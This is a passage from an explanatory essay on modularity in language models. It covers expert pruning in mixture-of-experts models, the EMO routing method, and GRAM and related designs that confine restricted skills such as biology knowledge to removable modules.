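Zhou and colleagues also found that the choice of neurons can matter a lot. They kept half of the expert neurons in a Qwen3 model and tested it on a standard programming test. The model solved under 1% of the problems when they chose the half to suit eleven domains, but 63% when they chose it to suit five domains of open-ended tasks. In the Llama experiment, by contrast, targeted and random pruning ended up equal, but only after long retraining.

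### Training a model to come apart

All these studies look for modularity in models that nobody trained to be modular by subject, but developers can also impose it. Wang, Bhagia and Min did so with EMO, a mixture-of-experts model with 14 billion weights, by changing one step of the routing. For each training document, the router averages the weight it gives each expert over all the tokens and puts the highest-ranking experts in a pool. It then selects each token's eight experts only from that pool. Since a document usually stays on one subject, experts that serve the same subject tend to end up in the same pools.

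They then kept only the experts most relevant to a given subject and deleted the rest.

| Experts kept | Loss of accuracy, EMO | Loss of accuracy, standard model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 1 point | About 10 points |
| 12.5% | About 3 points | About 15 points |

The full models scored about 43% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so a loss of 15 points leaves the standard model little better than chance. Better methods of choosing experts didn't fix this. EMO's full model performed about as well as the standard one overall, so the constraint did little harm.

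EMO falls between modularity found in a model and modularity imposed by training. Its developers restricted each document to a limited pool of experts, but they didn't supply a list of subjects or assign experts to particular subjects. Earlier systems such as FlexOlmo and BTX trained separate experts on subjects people chose in advance.

Keeping a skill is also a different test from removing one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mathematics and history each work well with a set of 32 experts, and that the two sets share 20. An engineer could keep either set and get a useful small model, but deleting the mathematics set would leave history with only 12 of its experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that developers could switch off groups of experts for gambling or adult content, but their main experiments measure how well the kept experts perform, not how well the rest of the model works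 without them.

Other methods train a model from the start so that a skill can be removed later. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes GRAM, a model with a core for general knowledge and an extra module for each restricted skill. Labels on the training data, rather than a learned router, determine which weights each example can change, and developers later switch off the modules that a given user shouldn't have. If developers also let the data for a restricted skill change the core, the model becomes better at that skill but less modular, because some of the skill then lies outside its module.

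GRAM is weak evidence about what general learning produces, because its developers decide which capabilities get modules. If they labelled the chess games in its training data, GRAM could presumably have a chess module too, but that module wouldn't answer Fodor any more than Queen does.

Overlap between subjects is a problem even for imposed modules. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method that confines knowledge of biology to removable weights in a model trained on Wikipedia. It measures the loss of general knowledge and, separately, of knowledge close to biology, because a fact about infection may be needed for both biology and medicine. Chess should be easier to remove in this respect, because little else depends on knowing how to play against the Sicilian Defence. However, even if chess knowledge has little use elsewhere, the model may still store it in neurons that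 it uses for other things.
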